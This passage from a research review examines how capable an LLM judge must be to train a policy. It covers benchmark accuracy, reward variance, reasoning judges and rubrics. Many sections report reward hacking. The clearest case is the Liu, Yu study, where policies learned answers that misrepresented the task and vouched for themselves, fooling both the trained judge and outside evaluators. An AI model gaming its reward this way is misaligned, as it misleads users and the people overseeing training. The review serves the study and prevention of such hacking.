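Wang acknowledges other limits in the preprint. It covers one task, one prompt and one training recipe, which has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each pairing had only two to four runs. The correlations treat the 12 pairings as independent, although they share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest. Wang chose some of the measures, including the plateau, after seeing early results. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all the computation and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results. At least one citation is wrong. The preprint reports that Gao and colleagues found that their result on policy size conflicted with other internal findings, but their footnote is about how much data preference models need.

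Only one pairing had a judge smaller than its policy. Qwen3-0.6B judged the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which fooled it almost completely, with a plateau of 0.98. But the policy fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge just as thoroughly and no later, so there was no sign that the smaller judge's size made it easier to fool. The smaller judge could also solve 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as the policy, so the gap between them was more in size than in ability. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the policy moved further ahead of its judge, but only by about 6 points before hacking took over. Their weakened judge probably started much further behind, since it was unlikely to solve the problems itself, but the faster hacking in that test fits both accounts.

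### How a stronger policy changes the judge's accuracy

Any account of how capable a judge must be has to consider the policy too, because a judge's accuracy depends on which policy's answers it reads. Wang tested four judges on answers from both policies, and all four were less accurate on the stronger policy's answers.

| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Wrong answers accepted, 0.5B policy (start → late) | Wrong answers accepted, 1.5B policy (start → late) |
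|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 | 45% → 91% | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% |

At the start, every judge accepted more of the stronger policy's wrong answers than the weaker policy's, as the gap account would predict. This is probably because a better policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to spot. Late in training, only one judge had a higher false positive rate with the stronger policy than with the weaker one. The other judges' rates were lower or about the same.

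Both accounts may therefore be partly right. The policy's strength affects the judge's accuracy at the start of training, and the judge's weaknesses seem to determine most of what happens afterwards. The effect on initial accuracy is small for policies as close in ability as Wang's, but it can be much larger. In the earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, the judge missed far more of a stronger model's wrong answers than of a weaker one's. A minimum accuracy for a judge therefore applies only to answers like those of the policy it will train.

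## Whether a judge's test accuracy predicts the result of training

Developers often choose a judge by its score on a published test. A minimum test score would be useful only if judges with higher scores also trained better policies. In experiments that check this, a judge with a much higher score usually does train a better policy, but when two judges' scores are close, the lower-scoring one can train the better policy.

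### How fixed tests score a judge

A fixed test consists of prompts, answers that various models wrote in advance, and a record of which answers are better. The judge's score is how often it agrees with that record. *RewardBench* (2024) uses prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor built from new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

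*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the newer test as 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties subset, each case has one chosen and three rejected answers, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the older test. This partly explains the lower scores. If a judge prefers the good answer to any one bad answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it picks the good answer out of four only 73% of the time (0.9³). The real drop would be smaller, because all three comparisons involve the same good answer and their errors overlap. Still, a required score of 80% would be much harder to reach on the newer test than on the older one.

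*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer, and gives less weight to style. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. When the test appeared, GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and preference models scored 59–64%. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 14 points. A year later, in Tian and colleagues' study of overconfidence, Qwen3-235B-A22B reached 77.4% on JudgeBench pairs. These results predate the strongest models of 2026, so they don't show how hard the test is for today's best judges.

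### How closely scores track training

Malik and colleagues report that scores on their test correlate highly with how well a preference model works in later use. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked a similar claim by running the whole training process. They measured preference models with 12 metrics in 12 domains, used the models to train policies, and had people compare the policies on a large crowdsourcing platform. They then used the results to build a benchmark meant to predict those human preferences. Raychev and colleagues cite this work as evidence that accuracy on fixed answers can poorly predict the result of training.

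Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship in a more controlled setting. They trained ten preference models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the reference evaluator, with the other nine as its imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench with the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved when trained on the substitute. For example, if training on the reference evaluator raised quality from 2 to 4 and training on the substitute raised it to 3.2, the share would be 0.6.

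The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 when the preference model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Accuracy therefore helped predict the result, but preference models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

Accuracy would determine the result if a judge's errors were pure noise. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow normal distributions. Let d be the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true quality. An answer that scores one point above average is then, on average, d points better than average. Under these assumptions, which Wen and colleagues use as a baseline,

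accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

| Accuracy on pairs | True gain per point of extra score (d) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

Some pairings were far from this curve. As selection became stronger, true quality hardly declined with one reference evaluator but declined for almost every substitute with another, although the accuracies were similar. Systematic errors, like those Egashira and colleagues planted, would have this effect.

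The choice of test answers also affects how well accuracy predicts the result of training. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs contain a high-quality answer and a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards high-quality answers, where the judge has to make finer distinctions. A test full of obviously bad answers does little to measure that ability. Using more answers per prompt raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Calibration error had almost no relationship with the outcome of reinforcement learning (0.06).

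Matching the subject of the test to the subject of training helped less than one might expect. The correlation between accuracy on a subject's prompts and results in that subject was 0.53 for coding but only 0.15 for mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

A fixed test usually contains other models' answers, but during training the judge scores only the policy's answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five preference models that differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, Pythia-2.8B. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. A larger preference model, which served as the reference evaluator, labeled all the pairs.

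| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who chose by the last column would pick the model that was worst at judging this policy. Razin and colleagues found that preference models trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking when they had high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own answers.

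Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on answers by the model they were going to train. The preference models used in the two studies could explain the difference. Wen's models had all learned from the same kind of data with different amounts of random error, so a model that was worse on one set of answers was probably worse on most others too. Razin's models had learned from different kinds of answers and were good at different things. Judges from different developers are probably more like Razin's models, so a developer has good reason to test them on answers by the model it is going to train.

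### Rewards that barely differ

Even a judge with perfect accuracy on the policy's answers may train the policy poorly if it gives them all nearly the same score. Training favours answers with above-average rewards, so it changes the policy little when the rewards barely differ. Razin and colleagues call this spread reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores across answers that the policy is likely to give.

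Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt with equal probability, and two judges score them.

| Answer | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| **Variance of the scores** | | 0.0005 | 0.065 |
| **Covariance with true quality** | | 0.0085 | 0.0475 |

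In the simplest case, where training can adjust each answer's probability separately, true quality at first rises at a rate proportional to the covariance in the last row. This covariance is the average, over the four answers, of the score's distance from the average score times the answer's distance from average quality. The policy improves 5.6 times as fast under judge B, although B gets a third of the pairs wrong. B's errors do little harm here because it still gives its highest score to the best answer. If it gave that score to a bad answer, the policy would quickly get worse.

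Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time about 10 times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate preference model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is almost completely inaccurate. This second proof uses an extreme case in which the inaccurate model gives one very good answer a much higher reward than everything else. It shows that accuracy can fail to predict training speed, but not that it usually does.

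To test the theory, they compressed the reference evaluator's scores while keeping their order. The resulting preference model had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imperfect models. The policy trained with it improved significantly more slowly than policies trained with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect model even worked better than the reference evaluator, whose variance was 0.26. In longer training with an imperfect model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall through reward hacking. High variance therefore speeds up early learning, while accuracy matters more for how long the improvement lasts.

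Across these models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's true improvement after one pass through the data. Accuracy correlated negatively with improvement, partly because the set included a model built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. There were only a handful of models, so the exact figures mean little.

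The reward variance also depends on the policy. If a judge's scores differ only between answers that a policy almost never gives, that policy learns almost nothing from them, though another policy might learn a great deal. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public preference models with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4. Which model gave the best training result depended on the policy being trained, and it was not always the most accurate model. The model with the lowest test score produced the highest reward variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but true quality did not rise with it because the model was too inaccurate.

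Some training algorithms reduce this problem. The size of the difference between scores has no effect in online DPO, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would stretch judge A's scores to the same spread as B's. Judge A's policy would then improve about twice as fast as B's. But division can't restore differences that are missing from the scores. If judge A had to give whole-number scores out of ten, all four answers would get a 5 and the policy would learn nothing from them. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO in practice.

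### Judges that test better and train worse

Raychev and colleagues asked whether judges that reason before choosing also train better policies. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B as their reference evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as better. The evaluator gave its verdicts without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used its verdicts to train two judges at each of five sizes: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one to name the better story immediately and used GRPO to train the other to reason first, with a reward for the correct final verdict.

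On the fixed test, the reasoning judge was more accurate at every size. The researchers then used the judges in online DPO to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for about 460 steps. The reference evaluator compared the resulting stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The table shows the best rating reached with the immediate judge minus the best reached with the reasoning judge.

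| Policy | Judge | Lead of the immediate judge's policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the less accurate judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. Policies trained with reasoning judges also ended training further below their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. Each setting had only one training run per judge, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

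Accuracy predicted training results poorly even between versions of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each version. The version from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, gave better rewards than the final one, so training the judge until its accuracy stopped rising would have made its rewards worse.

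Larger differences in accuracy mattered, at least for a time. Training the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2% and its policy's best rating from 542 to 803. But that policy then declined to 501 by step 460, when the untrained judge's policy was at 542. During the decline, the trained judge rated its policy more and more highly. The trained immediate judge's policy stayed ahead of the untrained one's throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476.

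Judge size predicted the result more consistently, especially for immediate judges. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best ratings were 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719 for immediate judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. These ratings can't be compared with those in the previous paragraph, which come from a different set of comparisons. Among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, with 1,507 against 1,451. A fit to all 16 runs associates each doubling of an immediate judge's size with about 136 extra points and each doubling of the policy's size with about 176, but this may not hold in other settings.

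Policy size affected how long a reasoning judge remained useful. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The gap account predicts this pattern, since a stronger policy should exploit the same judge sooner. But with the immediate judge, the largest policy peaked at step 450, so policy size alone doesn't explain the early decline.

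The result also depended heavily on how strongly DPO restrained the policy. With an immediate judge, loosening this restraint by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best rating from below 400 to above 1,100, a difference that no test of the judge alone could have predicted.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to story quality, because the ratings come from a model trained on Reddit votes. When its ratings peaked, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the immediate judge of the same size began 94% of its stories with the same line, which a human reader might not like. The reference evaluator also gives immediate verdicts and belongs to the same model family as the judges, so it may share preferences with the immediate judges that people don't have. Raychev and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It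 preferred the immediate judge's policy in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%, which neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

### Judges that learn a reference evaluator's reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seemed to find the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons at length before giving a score from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores. The judges without reasoning learned only the scores. The main reasoning judges also learned to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning, and were then trained further with GRPO. They used the judges to train three policies, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

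The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference evaluator on fixed answers alongside the result of training with that judge. It measures agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Policies' scores from the reference evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from the evaluator | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
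| 4B, reasoning, trained by GRPO only | 85.1 | Never became high |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by GRPO only | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 4B, imitates the evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, imitates the evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | Became very high |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while one of the lowest-agreement judges seemed to succeed. No cut-off on this test would have separated the judges that failed from those that seemed to succeed. Among judges without reasoning, a larger one delayed reward hacking and led to a higher peak, but every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge was hacking it by the end.

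The high scores didn't mean that the training had worked well. The policies' scores from the reference evaluator rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. The researchers read roughly 100 answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, and all of them followed a strategy the policy had learned for misleading evaluators. The answers didn't do what users asked, and they included text that misrepresented the task and vouched for the answer. The researchers revised the evaluator's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the evaluator still didn't detect it.

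The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar strategy and scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. That judge had agreed with the reference evaluator on 94.8% of fixed pairs.

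The best judges passed the durable threshold by the reference evaluator's standard, because their policies kept improving until the end of training, but they failed it by any standard that users would recognise. A judge that learns to reason like a particular evaluator probably also learns to miss the same flaws, so a policy that exploits one of them can get high scores from both models. Only reading the answers revealed the hacking here, because the reference evaluator could not detect it.

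### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by GRPO on final verdicts alone. When Liu, Yu and colleagues did the same, their judges also produced poor policies. Their reasoning judges did well only after imitating the reference evaluator's reasoning, which Raychev's evaluator couldn't provide because it gave immediate verdicts. Both studies found that a reasoning judge trained only to reach the right verdict can be accurate on fixed answers and still be a poor source of rewards. One possible reason, which neither study tested directly, is that such training never checks the reasoning, and that reasoning may lead to the right verdict on familiar answers but not on new ones.

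The two studies' results conflict mainly on judges that don't reason, which performed fairly well in one study and failed in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Stories | General instructions |
| Judge's output | Choice between two answers | Mostly a score for one answer |
| Training | Online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO without a drift penalty, up to 1,200 steps |
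| Reference evaluator | 32B, immediate verdict | 120B, long reasoning |
| Most successful judge | Immediate verdict | Long reasoning |

The last two rows suggest a simple explanation. In each study, the judge that appeared to work best reached its verdicts in the same way as the reference evaluator. A policy trained to score well with such a judge will probably score well with the evaluator too, whether or not its answers are good. If so, these experiments measure how closely a judge's verdicts match the evaluator's, even on unusual answers, rather than how well the judge recognises quality. Human ratings of the final policies would help settle the question, but neither study collected them.

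The form of the judge's output explains less than one might expect, because when Liu's team switched to judges that compared pairs, the reasoning judge again appeared to perform better. The length of training may matter more. The misleading strategy emerged late, so a shorter experiment might have missed it, although the two studies' training lengths can't be compared directly because their steps differ in size.

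### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

Average accuracy gives little weight to rare errors like the one triggered by "python". Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict reward hacking from individual errors instead. They used 14 known kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded answers it should produce in each training step:

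exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this kind × share of them the judge accepts

For example, suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% have one kind of flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure (the expected number of such answers accepted per step) is 3.1. If 0.3% have another kind of flaw and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is 0.7. These exposures predict that the policy will exploit the first flaw, although the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

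Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems in 36 main runs with seven judges, which compared each answer with the correct one. The policy exploited some kind of answer in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first kind it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in only six. For the 24 runs with the four main judges, the next table shows how well each measure separated the exploited kinds of answer from the rest.

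| Measure taken before training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts this kind of answer | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes it | 0.847 |
| The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that exploitation was more common with the more accurate judges. Accuracy is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is a single number for each judge and set of problems, so it can't predict which of 14 errors a policy will find. But it also failed at the easier task of predicting which of two judges would be exploited more often. A fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading ordinary answers but more likely to accept worthless ones.

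In Lyu's study, the six judges tested on the policy's own answers all had a balanced accuracy (the average of the rates for right and wrong answers) of at least 0.93. That corresponds to a J of at least 0.86, far above the informative threshold, yet several of these judges still came to reward worthless answers. In Wang's study, by contrast, AUC on the policy's own answers ranked three new judges correctly. Wang's policies learned to write plausible wrong solutions, which an ordinary sample of answers already contains, whereas Lyu's policies exploited their judges with answers so unusual that such a sample would contain almost none.

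Exposure also predicted exploitation with judges that the researchers had set aside. With the four main judges, the policy had never exploited a kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92. This cut-off correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with three other judges. Before ten further runs, the researchers recorded which kind of answer they expected the policy to exploit first, and they were right in nine. In four of these, the policy first exploited the kind that the judge accepted less often, because it wrote that kind about four to six times as often as the alternative.

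The method is practical because estimating how often the policy wrote each kind of answer took only 4,000 samples, about 5% of the answers generated in one training run. However, exposure predicts only what happens first. In some runs, another kind of answer later took over because the judge accepted it more often. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a worthless answer may be the only one in its group to receive a reward. On easy problems, even kinds of answer with exposures as high as 9.4 were not exploited.

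The predictions also depended on knowing which kinds of answer to look for. The untrained policy almost never wrote any of the 14 kinds, so Lyu and colleagues added examples of them to its fine-tuning data. Without those examples, the policy didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. A developer can use the method to check a judge for known weaknesses, but not to find a strategy that nobody would have known to measure, like the one Liu's policies developed after hundreds of steps.

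## How rubrics, reference answers and repeated votes lower the requirement

A judge's mistakes depend on the question as well as the model. To say which of two answers is better, the judge must decide what matters, check each point and weigh the results. A developer can do part of this work by giving the judge a list of criteria or a correct answer for comparison, or can ask it several times and combine the verdicts. If these aids help enough, the same model can be good enough in one set-up and too weak in another, so the minimum capability depends on the prompt and aids used.

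### One broad judgment as several narrow ones

With a rubric, the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each of several criteria. The usual reward is a weighted average of its verdicts,

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight.

A rubric can also supply knowledge that the judge lacks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, to avoid overcorrection. One rubric criterion states the figure of 150 and another requires the reason, so the judge doesn't need the medical knowledge it would need to rate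 the answer unaided.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) relied mainly on 21 narrower yes-or-no statements about an answer, rather than a broad principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful". They tested judges of four sizes on 518 answers that they had labeled by hand. The largest judge was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others were trained with about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much compute.

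Suppose the vague principle is to politely refuse a request for malware. Four of the 21 statements cover most of its meaning. The table shows how often each judge was right about them.

| Check | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain a short apology? | 38.5% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| Does it say that it can't comply? | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
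| Does it criticise the user? | 77.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Does it add anything beyond the refusal? | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Average of all 21 checks | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |

Suppose the policy writes, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. You might enjoy a course on network security." Mu and colleagues' rules require a bare refusal, so this answer passes three checks and fails the last one. With equal weights, it should score 0.75. A judge that overlooks the second sentence gives it 1, the same as a bare refusal, so training does not push the policy to drop that sentence. The small judge was right on the last check only 8% of the time, although it did well on two of the others.

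Even its good results may not show much ability. On 13 of the 21 checks, the accuracies of the two smallest judges add up to within about one point of 100%, as they would if one judge always said yes and the other always said no. A judge that always gives the same answer has a J of zero, whether its accuracy is 94% or 8%. Splitting a principle into parts therefore doesn't guarantee that a weak judge can apply any of them.

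Mu and colleagues' weak judges were more useful than these verdicts suggest. Instead of the verdict, they used the probability of "yes" for each statement, and they fitted the weights to comparisons whose correct order they already knew. They then added the result to the score of a preference model trained only for helpfulness. When the policy should refuse outright, the combined reward ranked a faulty answer above the ideal one in only 5% of comparisons, even with the extra-small judge. The preference model alone could hardly tell these answers apart, so the information probably came from the judge's probabilities, which can vary even when the verdict is always the same. When the policy should help, the error rate was 33% with the extra-small judge and 1.5% with the large one. The answers were synthetic and written to show particular faults, so a policy's own answers may be harder to rank.

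The effect of judge size on training also depended on the target behavior. Policies trained with larger judges refused fewer safe requests, while the share of unsafe answers stayed about the same. Policies trained with the smallest judges learned to phrase refusals well, mainly because those judges rewarded refusing. Policies trained with medium-sized judges learned to refuse less often but not to phrase refusals well, and only the policy trained with the largest judge learned both. Human raters found 97% of a large policy's answers safe and 97% free of needless refusals when it was trained with the largest judge, compared with 100% and 85% for a policy trained on human safety labels.

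### The same judge with and without a rubric

Mu and colleagues didn't report how well the same judge would have done with one broad question. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on every item. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on the resulting preferences. In a second run, the 72B model scored the answers with nearly the same prompt but no checklist.

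| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed requirements) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

This judge was not useful by any of the five tests without the checklist, but with it the policy improved on all five. An example in the paper suggests why. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a string of fragments in several languages. With a checklist covering accuracy and completeness, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

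Part of the gain came from programs that checked items such as the number of times a letter appears. The FollowBench score without them was 73.8, so the checklist also helped on its own. But on the safety questions in RewardBench, checklist scores picked the better answer only 71.4% of the time, compared with 90.5% and 93.0% for two preference models. A checklist drawn from a harmful request probably lists what it would take to fulfil it, so for constitutional AI the criteria would have to come from the constitution.

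Gunjal and colleagues used judges of different sizes to train Qwen2.5-7B policies on medical questions. Each judge rated answers from 1 to 10, either unaided or with a rubric written for that question.

| Judge | Policy's score, rubric | Policy's score, no rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge with a rubric trained a better policy than any of the larger judges without one. But the evidence that rubrics are most helpful for small judges comes largely from this one judge, since the 14-billion-parameter judge gained only 0.1 points from a rubric.

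These judges read all the criteria together and gave a single rating, so the gain can't have come from asking narrower questions. In the main experiments, a single rating also worked somewhat better overall than separate verdicts combined with fixed weights. A generic rubric that applied the same criteria to every answer (correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness) did worse than rubrics written for each question. Specifying what a good answer to each question contains seems to matter more than having the judge rule on the criteria one at a time.

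### Narrow checks that judges still get wrong

A small judge's internal activity may indicate whether an answer meets a criterion even when its written verdict is wrong. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting a verdict from the same Qwen3 models: reading what the judge wrote, comparing its probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and fitting a linear probe to its internal activity. On science questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge had a macro-F1 of 0.443 with written verdicts, 0.449 with probabilities and 0.835 with the probe. An 8-billion-parameter judge reached 0.609 with written verdicts. Training with the small judge and probe raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With the larger judge's written verdicts, which took 10.7 times as long to produce, the policy scored 0.594. The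 probe was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the macro-F1 scores also measure agreement with GPT-4o.

When judges that write their verdicts make errors on single criteria, they are usually too lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on answers to medical questions. The error figures are shares of all verdicts, so each row adds up to 100%.

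| Judge | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly credits a criterion | Wrongly rejects a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Size predicts judging accuracy poorly here as well, since the 20-billion-parameter judge did far better than the 30-billion-parameter one. Judges differ more in accuracy on harder criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, in which 18 judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, or a J of 0.11 to 0.70.

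Mahmoud and colleagues then trained policies with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges, using the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate test in which doctors wrote the criteria, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving. The pattern with GPT-4o-mini was about the same for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which fits the judge account better than the gap account. These findings also cast some doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' results, because GPT-4o-mini scored their final policies.

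The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), when it left the required point unstated (35%), or when it was merely on a similar topic (29%). In a third of the cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied one. A developer could prevent many of these mistakes by splitting the criterion, but that wouldn't stop a judge from mistaking a related idea for the right one.

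Rubrics don't remove a judge's bias toward irrelevant features either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to the rubric score when an answer had a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a particular layout, a blessing or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two datasets and compared the biased reward with the score before the bonus. Hacking began in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. As in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with trigger phrases, hacking depended on how the feature related to good answers. On both datasets, it began earlier when the feature was more common in successful answers during the first 60 steps.

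A bonus for self-praise could do a lot of damage. On the health questions, it lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while a clean reward raised it to 47.4. A general test could miss such a loss. In the runs on instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, against 33.3 for the policy trained on the clean reward, but it did slightly better on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this judge may also prefer self-praise.

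### Comparing with a reference answer

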